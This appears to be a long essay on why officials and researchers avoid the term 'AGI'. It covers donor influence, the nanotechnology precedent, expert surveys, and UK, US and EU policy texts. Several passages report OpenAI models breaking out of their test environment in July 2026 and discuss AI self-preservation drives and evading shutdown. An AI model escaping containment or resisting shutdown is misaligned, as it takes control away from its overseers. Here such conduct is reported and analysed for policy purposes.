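In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation's money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had a fellow, and that a fourth senator's fellow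 had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal, but many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest, as did a government watchdog quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Horizon Institute, which ran a fellowship programme, replied that it pursued no particular policy goals and didn't screen fellows for their views.

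A second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, includes the clearest case of distrust changing someone's vocabulary. Roel Dobbe, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, had first met effective altruists at Berkeley ten years earlier. Because they had since taken over the discussion of "AI safety", he stopped using that phrase for his own work and switched to "systems safety". He called the old phrase "a tainted word now". Dobbe's own explanation is better evidence of why he changed terms than any theory of hype, but he is only one researcher, and the term he dropped was "AI safety", not "AGI".

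Senior officials have also objected to the funding behind warnings about AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a worldwide campaign of warnings about "Godlike" AI, according to Fortune (2025). Sacks pointed to a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and blamed the gap on "propaganda money". The poll can't show that the money caused the gap, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. Sacks had also long opposed regulating technology, so he may have already opposed the campaign and later used its funding as an argument against it.

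Distrust did not keep the safety community out of government in 2023. The same Politico articles that quote people calling effective altruism a "cult" describe its members as dominating the AI debate in the White House and Congress.

Their background can still make it harder to win over new allies. Humans First, a campaign that tried to bring Trump supporters into the argument about dangerous AI, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, the conservative organizer Amy Kremer said the idea had been good in theory but was never going to work. "Our lexicon is different," she said, and so was everything else about how the two sides operated.

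### Competition with present harms

Other critics object to what talk of AGI leaves out. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former effective altruist, made the best-known version of this argument in *First Monday* in 2024. Their paper uses the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that its racist, sexist and ableist attitudes persist. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They think nobody should be trying to build AGI, and want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, since these can be tested.

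The movement's intellectual origins can't settle whether its warnings are true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, but the correlation coefficient is still a valid measure. Origins are more relevant to values, Gebru and Torres's main subject. If a movement inherited a narrow idea of which lives count as successful, that idea could affect which harms it notices. Campos and Schiff confirm that the early AI risk institutes had strong transhumanist roots, but showing that the movement also inherited prejudice would take evidence about what its members believe and do now.

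The separate claim about attention depends on whether talk of extinction takes time and money away from work on present harms or adds to the total. Two Democrats in Congress made comments to Politico that give some support to the first possibility. Senator Cory Booker said he worried about existential risks, but that most Americans didn't realize AI was already choosing between their résumés. Representative Ted Lieu noticed that very few of the people who warned him about existential threats ever asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

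Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Politico that when she worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors pressed researchers to concentrate on global catastrophes, even at the expense of other topics, to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats had begun long before the first such grant. If Connell is right, donors' money changed what some scientists studied, though her example concerns pandemics rather than AI.

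Lieu's remark shows what lobbyists asked for, but not what Congress would have done without them. Campos and Schiff report that the AI ethics movement, which focuses on problems such as bias and transparency, has been unusually successful for a new field, and that government documents on AI very commonly devote large sections to ethics. Warnings of extinction have evidently not pushed those subjects out of official papers, though governments can write about bias without doing anything to reduce it. Researchers have also tested the distraction claim in experiments on members of the public, which are better evidence than anecdotes of how readers respond.

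Some philosophers think the rivalry rests partly on too narrow a definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to the field if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They note that many safety researchers and organizations talk as if the field were narrower. Under the broad definition, a team checking whether a bank's software unfairly rejects Black applicants is doing safety research, and so is a team testing whether a model will resist being switched off. People could then compare projects on their merits without first asking which camp they came from.

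The broad definition removes a reason for hostility, but a committee with one free afternoon must still choose between the bank case and the off-switch case. To choose well, it needs to know how bad each harm would be, how likely it is and whether a law would help. A critic who says only that extinction is a distraction skips those questions, as does a campaigner who says that extinction is so bad that nothing else matters.

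In another reply, Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, told Politico that critics had once called the foundation's work on pandemics speculative, and that after COVID it wished it had done more sooner. He argued that evidence about catastrophes is always scarce before they happen, so its scarcity doesn't show that the concern is unfounded. That is correct, but evidence would be just as scarce for an invented danger, so his argument justifies investigating the concern but not believing it.

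People who work on the present harms of AI say they resist talk of AGI because it diverts attention from those harms. This belief probably causes some of the resistance, and would even if no attention had actually been diverted.

### Risks that officials know how to handle

Officials find it easiest to work on a risk that they can define, trace to someone and act on. If a factory sells contaminated meat, a food inspector can name the bacterium, find the factory and order a recall. An official who is told that "AGI might end civilization" doesn't learn from that what to measure, whom to inspect or what action to order.

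In 2023 Ted Lieu said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems and called for regulation. By 2024 he co-chaired the House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on them. He told Politico (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*) that maybe people should be scared of frontier models, but that to write a law he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop".

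Lieu's record supports his explanation. In April 2023 he and Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to bar the Pentagon from letting an AI launch a nuclear weapon on its own. Nuclear war is as catastrophic as most scenarios associated with AGI, but the bill specified an action, an organization that might take it and a rule to prevent it. That November, a campaigner from the Future of Life Institute urged Lieu to restrict the release of details about AI models so that bad actors couldn't use them, and he would not commit. The contrast suggests that vagueness put him off more than the scale of the possible catastrophe did.

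Lieu is only one politician, however, and a new lobbying campaign against strict rules also began between 2023 and 2024, with backers including IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lieu might have asked for a specific harm because legislators need one, because lobbyists had taught Congress to ask, or for both reasons. Legislators are also freer than civil servants, who have to defend a rule after it passes, so Lieu's case may understate how much a regulator needs precision. Shortages of staff and time probably add to the difficulty.

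The fear of looking foolish is harder to document, because few people admit to it. Booker came close when he called the worst scenarios a "Terminator nightmare" while saying that they concerned him. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Politico that the movement's members stood out in Washington for making abstract arguments about an abstract concern with the highest possible stakes. An official who repeats those arguments to a sceptical boss risks seeming just as odd. That is a plausible reason to avoid the term "AGI", but neither remark shows that an official avoided it for that reason.

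Policymakers do not always dismiss an undefined risk. After a Senate forum in October 2023, Schumer told reporters that some participants worried about the worst dangers and others did not. "When it's that severe, we can't take the risk," he said. For Schumer at least, the possible harm was large enough to justify looking into the risk, though that is much easier than legislating against it.

### How US policy left grey goo behind

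Nanotechnology is a close historical comparison, and the first known use of the word "AGI" was in Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published a book about "assemblers", self-copying machines of the kind Gubrud later wrote about. Drexler warned that escaped copies might consume the living world as raw material, an outcome that became known as grey goo.

Drexler's ideas helped to make nanotechnology attractive. Selin (2007), in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology*, argues that speculative claims gave the field legitimacy when it was still "more of a dream than reality", and that people later applied the term to current work so that the field could begin to produce results. The physicist Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, doubts that it was a new scientific field, though it had become a dominant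 theme of international science policy. Chemists and materials scientists were now doing research under a name that many people associated with the end of the world.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, made the best-known challenge to Drexler. Smalley argued that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, that there would be no room for so many fingers, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes in living cells already assemble molecules without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Their exchange appeared in Chemical & Engineering News on 1 December 2003 and ended with Smalley accusing Drexler of having "scared our children".

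The New Atlantis complained that this was an emotional appeal, and that fear alone was not a reason to dismiss Drexler's version of nanotechnology. In *The Drexler-Smalley Debate*, the philosopher Otávio Bueno finds that Drexler and Smalley disagreed about the field's goals and methods, and even about what an assembler was, so each could think he had won.

Sociologists have treated the dispute over nanotechnology as boundary work. In *Bounding an emerging technology* (2011), Kaplan and Radin argue that deciding whose research counts as nanotechnology, and who may speak for it, affects funding and legislation. They also hold the press partly responsible, because science journalists reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two extreme positions by staging a debate between two men. Granqvist and Laurila studied how the communities around nanotechnology used framing to negotiate their positions.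 They found that the emerging field tested the usual hierarchy between these communities but also reproduced it.

A bill in the House of Representatives had asked for a feasibility study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term. The act that Congress passed asked instead about "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, a process chemists could already produce. President Bush signed it on 3 December 2003, two days after the exchange between Drexler and Smalley appeared, so the exchange can't have caused the change. But Smalley had been making his case in public since 2001 and could have influenced the wording earlier.

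Congress still asked for the frightening ideas to be studied. The act ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines, and told officials to consider whether nanotechnology might help to create AI "which exceeds human capacity". But these ideas received only studies, and the money went mainly to research on materials, electronics and medicine. The records fit Gieryn's account well, since established scientists had an interest in disowning grey goo and the idea did lose its place in policy. However, officials may simply have found Smalley's chemistry more convincing.

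The parallel with AGI holds in several respects. In both cases, a dramatic vision attracted people and money, then embarrassed some of those who had benefited from it. Officials could also choose a milder term that covered work already under way, as "general-purpose AI" does now. The press often presents the argument about AI as a contest between believers and sceptics, which makes it harder for people who reject the word "AGI" but still worry about loss of control to be heard.

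Smalley could speak for working chemists when he said that assemblers were impossible, and nobody had built one to prove him wrong. But today the companies with the most capable AI systems say they are building AGI or have already built it, and scientists as eminent as Yoshua Bengio are among those warning about it. Officials who want to leave the subject to respected experts will find that those experts disagree.

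The two fields are also funded differently. Nanotechnology researchers relied heavily on public grants, which Congress could have cut if it became frightened. AI companies have raised enormous private sums by promising AGI, so they have less reason to keep quiet about the frightening version of their technology and, if the critics of hype are right, some reason to advertise it.

The biggest difference is the evidence. Grey goo depended on a machine that existed only in drawings, so officials could ignore it without dismissing any experimental results. AI systems exist, and people can test how they behave. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, officials could investigate a specific failure by the company responsible without deciding whether the models were AGI.

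## Surveys of what experts and officials believe

Surveys taken since 2023 show that AI researchers are divided about AGI, and the results vary so much with the question that people can honestly cite them for opposite conclusions. If most researchers thought AGI was a fantasy, deference to expert opinion would be enough to explain why officials avoid the subject, without pointing to AI winters or distrust of donors.

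### What the 76% refers to

Sceptics can cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) quotes its finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and just over half were in North America.

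The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. People who chose the AGI questions may have had stronger views on the subject than those who skipped them.

The question was about scaling up, which means building larger versions of existing kinds of model with more data and computing power. Researchers who thought AGI impossible would have answered "very unlikely", but so would those who expected a new idea to produce it by 2030. Many respondents seem to have thought that existing models lacked symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the question on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level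 reasoning would have to be symbolic. That is an opinion about how to build such a machine and implies nothing about whether the machine would be safe.

In the same survey, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. People who fear AGI and people who dismiss the idea would both choose that answer, so the result can't be used to tell them apart.

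Gizmodo's headline, *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, fits the survey question. Salvaggio's title presents the result as a claim about timing, but that claim follows from the result only if nobody finds a better method soon.

The AAAI report also contains evidence that habit affects what researchers are willing to say. According to its chapter on ethics and safety, researchers learned from the AI winters to avoid speculating about the future, and many in machine learning once avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence". The chapter says that arguments about machines taking control "clashed with the academic AI community's general aversion to futuristic speculation". Stuart Russell, one of the chapter's two chairs, is well known for making such arguments, so he may have felt that aversion more than most. But this account appeared in a scientific society's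 own report, and it supports the historians' view that reputation played a part.

### When AGI might come, and how dangerous it might be

Other researchers have asked directly about timing and danger. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted the largest such survey in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted 18,459 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses (15%). Their main question about timing did not use the term "AGI" but asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

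Grace and colleagues asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which sounds like nearly the same event. This group's 50% date was 2116, about 70 years later than the first group's, and the researchers could not explain the gap. An official who wanted to treat AGI as a problem for a later century could quote 2116, and a campaigner who wanted urgent action could quote the earlier date.

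The answers about danger were more consistent. Respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On other questions, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5% or 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

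When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This may help explain what officials hear from experts. A professor who privately gives human extinction a 5% chance could still honestly tell a minister that public fears of AI are mostly confused, which would probably reassure the minister.

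The survey has two weaknesses. The first is that AI Impacts, the group behind it, is known for its interest in existential risk and its funders included Open Philanthropy, so critics could suspect that worried people were keener to reply. Enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample, though, because the invitations described the topic only vaguely and just 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. The second weakness is that most of the forecasts therefore came from people who hadn't studied the question closely. Those who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

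Smaller surveys from the period also found divided opinion. In autumn 2023, 231 experts and analysts answered questions for Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence*, and they split almost evenly on whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, to which 327 of a target population of 6,323 replied. On a question that did not depend on belief in AGI, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

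### Three per cent, or half?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects to asking AI researchers for such probabilities, on the grounds that it treats them as prophets, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other concerns. The team, from University College London, invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a different survey in June and July 2024. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

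The team asked whether respondents agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", without defining AGI. Of those who answered, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. This is consistent with the AAAI result, because a person can think that AGI is inevitable and that scaling won't produce it. But it makes it hard to argue that researchers as a group disbelieve in AGI.

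O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as the "normal technology" that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and that policymakers should concentrate on harms the public already cares about.

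The 3.4% doesn't show how many researchers think AI might cause extinction, because a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now. The share also looks smaller because O'Donovan and colleagues counted answers about "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" separately. Adding those three categories brings the total to about 10% at most. About nine in ten answers were still about something else, so a campaigner who told officials that extinction was AI researchers' main worry would be wrong.

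Belief that AGI is inevitable was only weakly associated with concern about its risks. Among researchers who held that belief, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't were much more likely to name hype (10% compared with 2%).

Both surveys had low response rates, as surveys of scientists often do, and neither can be taken to represent the whole field. Still, their results are compatible. Many researchers thought a catastrophe was possible, but few considered it their most pressing concern. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a third survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, that found similarly mixed views. In that survey, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public.

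### Do the doubters know the arguments?

When experts doubt that AI is dangerous, their doubt counts for more if they know the arguments that it is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tested whether they do. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

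Respondents rated nine statements, and their views were divided: 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since the last two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still think it deserves concern.

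Field also asked respondents how well they knew terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract exaggerates the problem by reporting that only 21% had heard of it. Even "the AI alignment problem", the challenge of making AI reliably pursue human values and interests, was unfamiliar to 33%.

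People who knew these terms tended to be more worried. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

The data are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. People who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the concern may have come before the knowledge. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the study. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was also weak, at –0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

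People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what safety researchers use the term to warn about. Researchers specialize, and 41% were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a statistical tool taught in machine-learning courses.

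Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. The same distinction matters when officials choose whom to consult about AI. A parliamentary committee that asks a distinguished expert on image recognition whether people could lose control of AI may hear from someone who has never studied the question. Whether the answer is alarming or reassuring, the committee should ask what the expert has read on the subject.

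### Newer forecasts, and what AI has done since

Some older forecasts now look inaccurate. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to take a set of famous open mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents expected this to happen 20 years after AI wrote a bestselling novel, which puts it in the 2040s at the earliest.

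In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months. Researchers' 2023 forecasts for mathematics were off by roughly two decades.

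That doesn't show they were equally wrong about everything else. Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check a proof, whereas nobody can check so quickly whether a system would make a good head teacher. The proofs also don't settle the AAAI question, because to score it people would have to agree on whether today's models are scaled-up versions of those from early 2025 and whether they count as AGI.

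More recent forecasts still put broad human-level ability decades away. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports the panel's forecasts of when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

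The test is demanding, because a single occupation in which people still did better would delay the date. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the mathematical results and before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so some members may have changed their minds. An official can reasonably cite these forecasts as evidence that AI won't soon match the best professionals at everything, but not as evidence that it won't become dangerous before it does.

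Employees of AI companies expect faster progress. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of the staff who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Both groups were polled in August and largely agreed about what AI could already do, so knowledge of current systems doesn't explain the difference. Staff may have seen stronger models that the public can't use, or they may be more optimistic because their jobs and shares depend on progress. The survey can't separate these explanations, nor can an official who hears a confident forecast from a company.

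### Few surveys of officials

Almost all of this evidence concerns researchers, company staff and professional forecasters. Surveys of what officials believe about AGI are rare. People who brief lawmakers can share impressions from meetings, but they don't meet a representative sample of officials.

The closest regular source is LEAP, because its members include people who work on policy. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. They write the briefings that officials read, but they don't have to defend a budget or answer to voters. For its *New Survey*, the research organization GovAI approached 92 experts on AGI safety and governance in 2023, and 51 replied, a far higher response rate (55%) than in the big surveys of researchers. But anyone described as an expert on AGI safety has presumably accepted that the subject is worth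 discussing, so their answers can't show how common resistance to it is.

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a public issue. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Most supported government oversight, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys. So in American local government, at least, officials who knew little about AI were not dismissing its risks. But town and county officials rarely deal with the most capable models, and both surveys came before most of the events that brought AGI into national politics.

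A more useful survey would ask national officials separately whether they would use the term "AGI" in an official paper, when they expect AI to match people at most cognitive tasks, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Without one, nobody can say how many officials who avoid the word also doubt the forecast or the risk.

### The complaint that officials believe too readily

Some critics think policymakers have the opposite problem. Salvaggio argued in Tech Policy Press in March 2025 that they were becoming too eager to please companies that promised AGI. He suggested that leaders facing problems with no immediate solution might crave the answer these companies were selling.

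Salvaggio's main example is a conversation between the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden's White House on AI. By Salvaggio's account, they first defined AGI as AI that could do anything a person can do at a computer, only better, and ended up defining it as systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. He points out that calculators and automatic telephone switchboards would meet the second definition. The example shows that at least one senior adviser took AGI seriously while using the term loosely. It doesn't show how common this was, and Salvaggio had no survey of officials to cite.

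The complaint is compatible with official resistance to the term "AGI" and to the framing of AGI risk. One part of a government might welcome the promise of AGI because it brings investment in data centres, while another removes the term from a paper on safety. Politicians might also believe companies about AGI's benefits but dismiss campaigners' warnings about its dangers.

Officials can prepare for AGI even if Salvaggio is right that it is unlikely soon. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and governments plan for floods that are less likely than that.

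His argument is stronger when he warns, as Hanna and Bender later did, against counting on AGI to solve the climate crisis. Relying on AGI makes sense only if it is very likely to arrive in time and work as expected. Preparing for an AI disaster is justified at a much lower probability, because the preparations can be worthwhile even if the disaster never happens.

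## What official documents say instead of AGI

Surveys of national officials may be rare, but governments publish a great deal of what their officials write. Many officials avoided the term "AGI" but still wrote about machines that people can't control. Others used the term years before ChatGPT made it familiar.

### General AI in 2016 and 2021

The White House discussed AGI by name in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2016 report from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The report used "General AI" or "AGI" for a "notional future AI system" that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The council's committee on technology thought such a system was at least decades away, and the cover letter called human-level AI very unlikely in the next 20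 years.

The committee concluded that long-term fears of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", for two reasons. The first was the forecast, which it supported by recalling earlier mistakes. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. The second reason, which didn't depend on the forecast, was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. The committee thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding longer-term research.

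That was a reasonable argument in 2016, when hiring computer scientists and funding safety research made sense whether a government feared AGI or dismissed it. The argument fails when the decision depends on which view the government holds. If a company wants to release a model that might evade its overseers, only officials who fear loss of control have a reason to delay it. The forecast also looks weaker now. Only half of the 20 years had passed when OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", though whether that refutes the cover letter depends on the definition of AGI.

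The UK government took a different approach five years later. In its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, it promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI that pursues aims its makers didn't intend. The Office for AI, a small government unit, was to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks and whether the government had enough technical expertise. The government also promised to consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue".

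The strategy did not define AGI or estimate when it might arrive. It moved straight on to deepfakes, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure, which it said had to be considered "here and now". The American committee had accepted that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence. Both governments put present risks first and left room to study later ones. They differed mainly in how respectable they made the later risks sound, since the Americans noted that the worst scenario had "long been the subject of science fiction stories", while the British included it in a national strategy without a similar remark.

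### Why Britain switched to "frontier AI"

Britain made "frontier AI" the subject of the first international AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Government scientists had explained the choice in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a UK government discussion paper that drew on more than 50 experts and was labelled "Not a statement of government policy".

Some of the scientists' objections to the concept of AGI were familiar ones about conflicting definitions and commercial motives. They added that independent experts generally couldn't inspect the models. The experts they consulted gave dates for AGI's arrival ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive. But the scientists' main objection was that a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, not on how many tasks it can do as well as people. A model that far surpassed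 people at some tasks and lagged at others probably wouldn't count as AGI, but it could still be dangerous. They therefore wrote that "a focus on the concept of AGI may not be productive."

The paper avoids the term "AGI" but still addresses the risk. It finds too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could threaten human existence if it were misaligned, misused or badly controlled, although many experts consider this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. The paper gives a clearer reason for avoiding the term than any other official text of the period, and that reason is not disbelief in the danger.

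The summit's joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), uses the same vocabulary. In it, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration mentions misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that don't do what people want.

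"Frontier AI" is in one respect a broader term than "AGI". The Bletchley Declaration applies it to highly capable general-purpose models and also to narrow systems with dangerous abilities, so a program that could only design toxins might qualify. The declaration doesn't compare AI with human ability, make forecasts or mention extinction. It imposes no duties on companies, but it says that those developing unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe.

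The signatories didn't explain why they preferred the term. One likely reason is that it let governments sign without settling whether AGI was possible or near. The drawback is that the frontier moves. A model that could break into a bank's computers in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2028, when nobody will call it a frontier model. The declaration's definition refers to "today's most advanced models", and if "today" means November 2023, many cheap models now qualify. Officials could accept that ambiguity in a declaration, but a law would have needed a clearer definition.

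### The EU's legal category

European legislators needed a term that companies could use to tell whether they were breaking the law. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, calls the models behind chatbots "general-purpose AI models." A legal introduction titled *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that the first draft did not include these models and links their addition to the rapid spread of generative AI.

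The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Its drafters wanted a clear definition, based on what the model can do, to "enable legal certainty", according to the explanatory text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97* page. The definition doesn't compare models with people, and it covers models that fall well short of AGI. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should normally count as general-purpose if its developer trained it on enough data in the usual way.

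The worries usually attached to AGI appear in the rules for a higher tier of models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission describes these as the most advanced models at any given time, plus any others with an equivalent impact. The category is close to what Britain calls frontier AI, except that developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The law's *Recital 110* lists the dangers that legislators had in mind. They include weapons, cyberattacks, bias, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control", a phrase also used at Bletchley.

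A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they are complying, goes further by requiring developers to assess four risks in every case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. To meet its obligations in Europe, a company therefore has to examine whether people could lose control of its model, but it doesn't have to form an opinion about AGI.

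The Act's definition excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This gap matters for loss of control because a model could escape at that stage, as an OpenAI model did during testing in July 2026. The Commission narrows the gap by interpreting some duties, including risk assessment, as applying during development. It is less clear how far those duties apply to a model that its developer never intends to sell.

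Legislators used the amount of computation in training to identify the top tier. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission can add models trained with less computation if their effects would be comparable. Anyone with a company's records can check whether a model passes the threshold, but they can't check in the same way whether it is AGI. However, the threshold is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because that also depends on the training methods.

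Such a number can quickly stop serving its purpose. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where legislators pick a stand-in for what they care about and technological change then makes it a poor match. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that officials had to change the figure six times in a decade. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warn of a similar problem in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, they say, but hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. In the version of the Act current on 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

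### One Chinese term for two English ones

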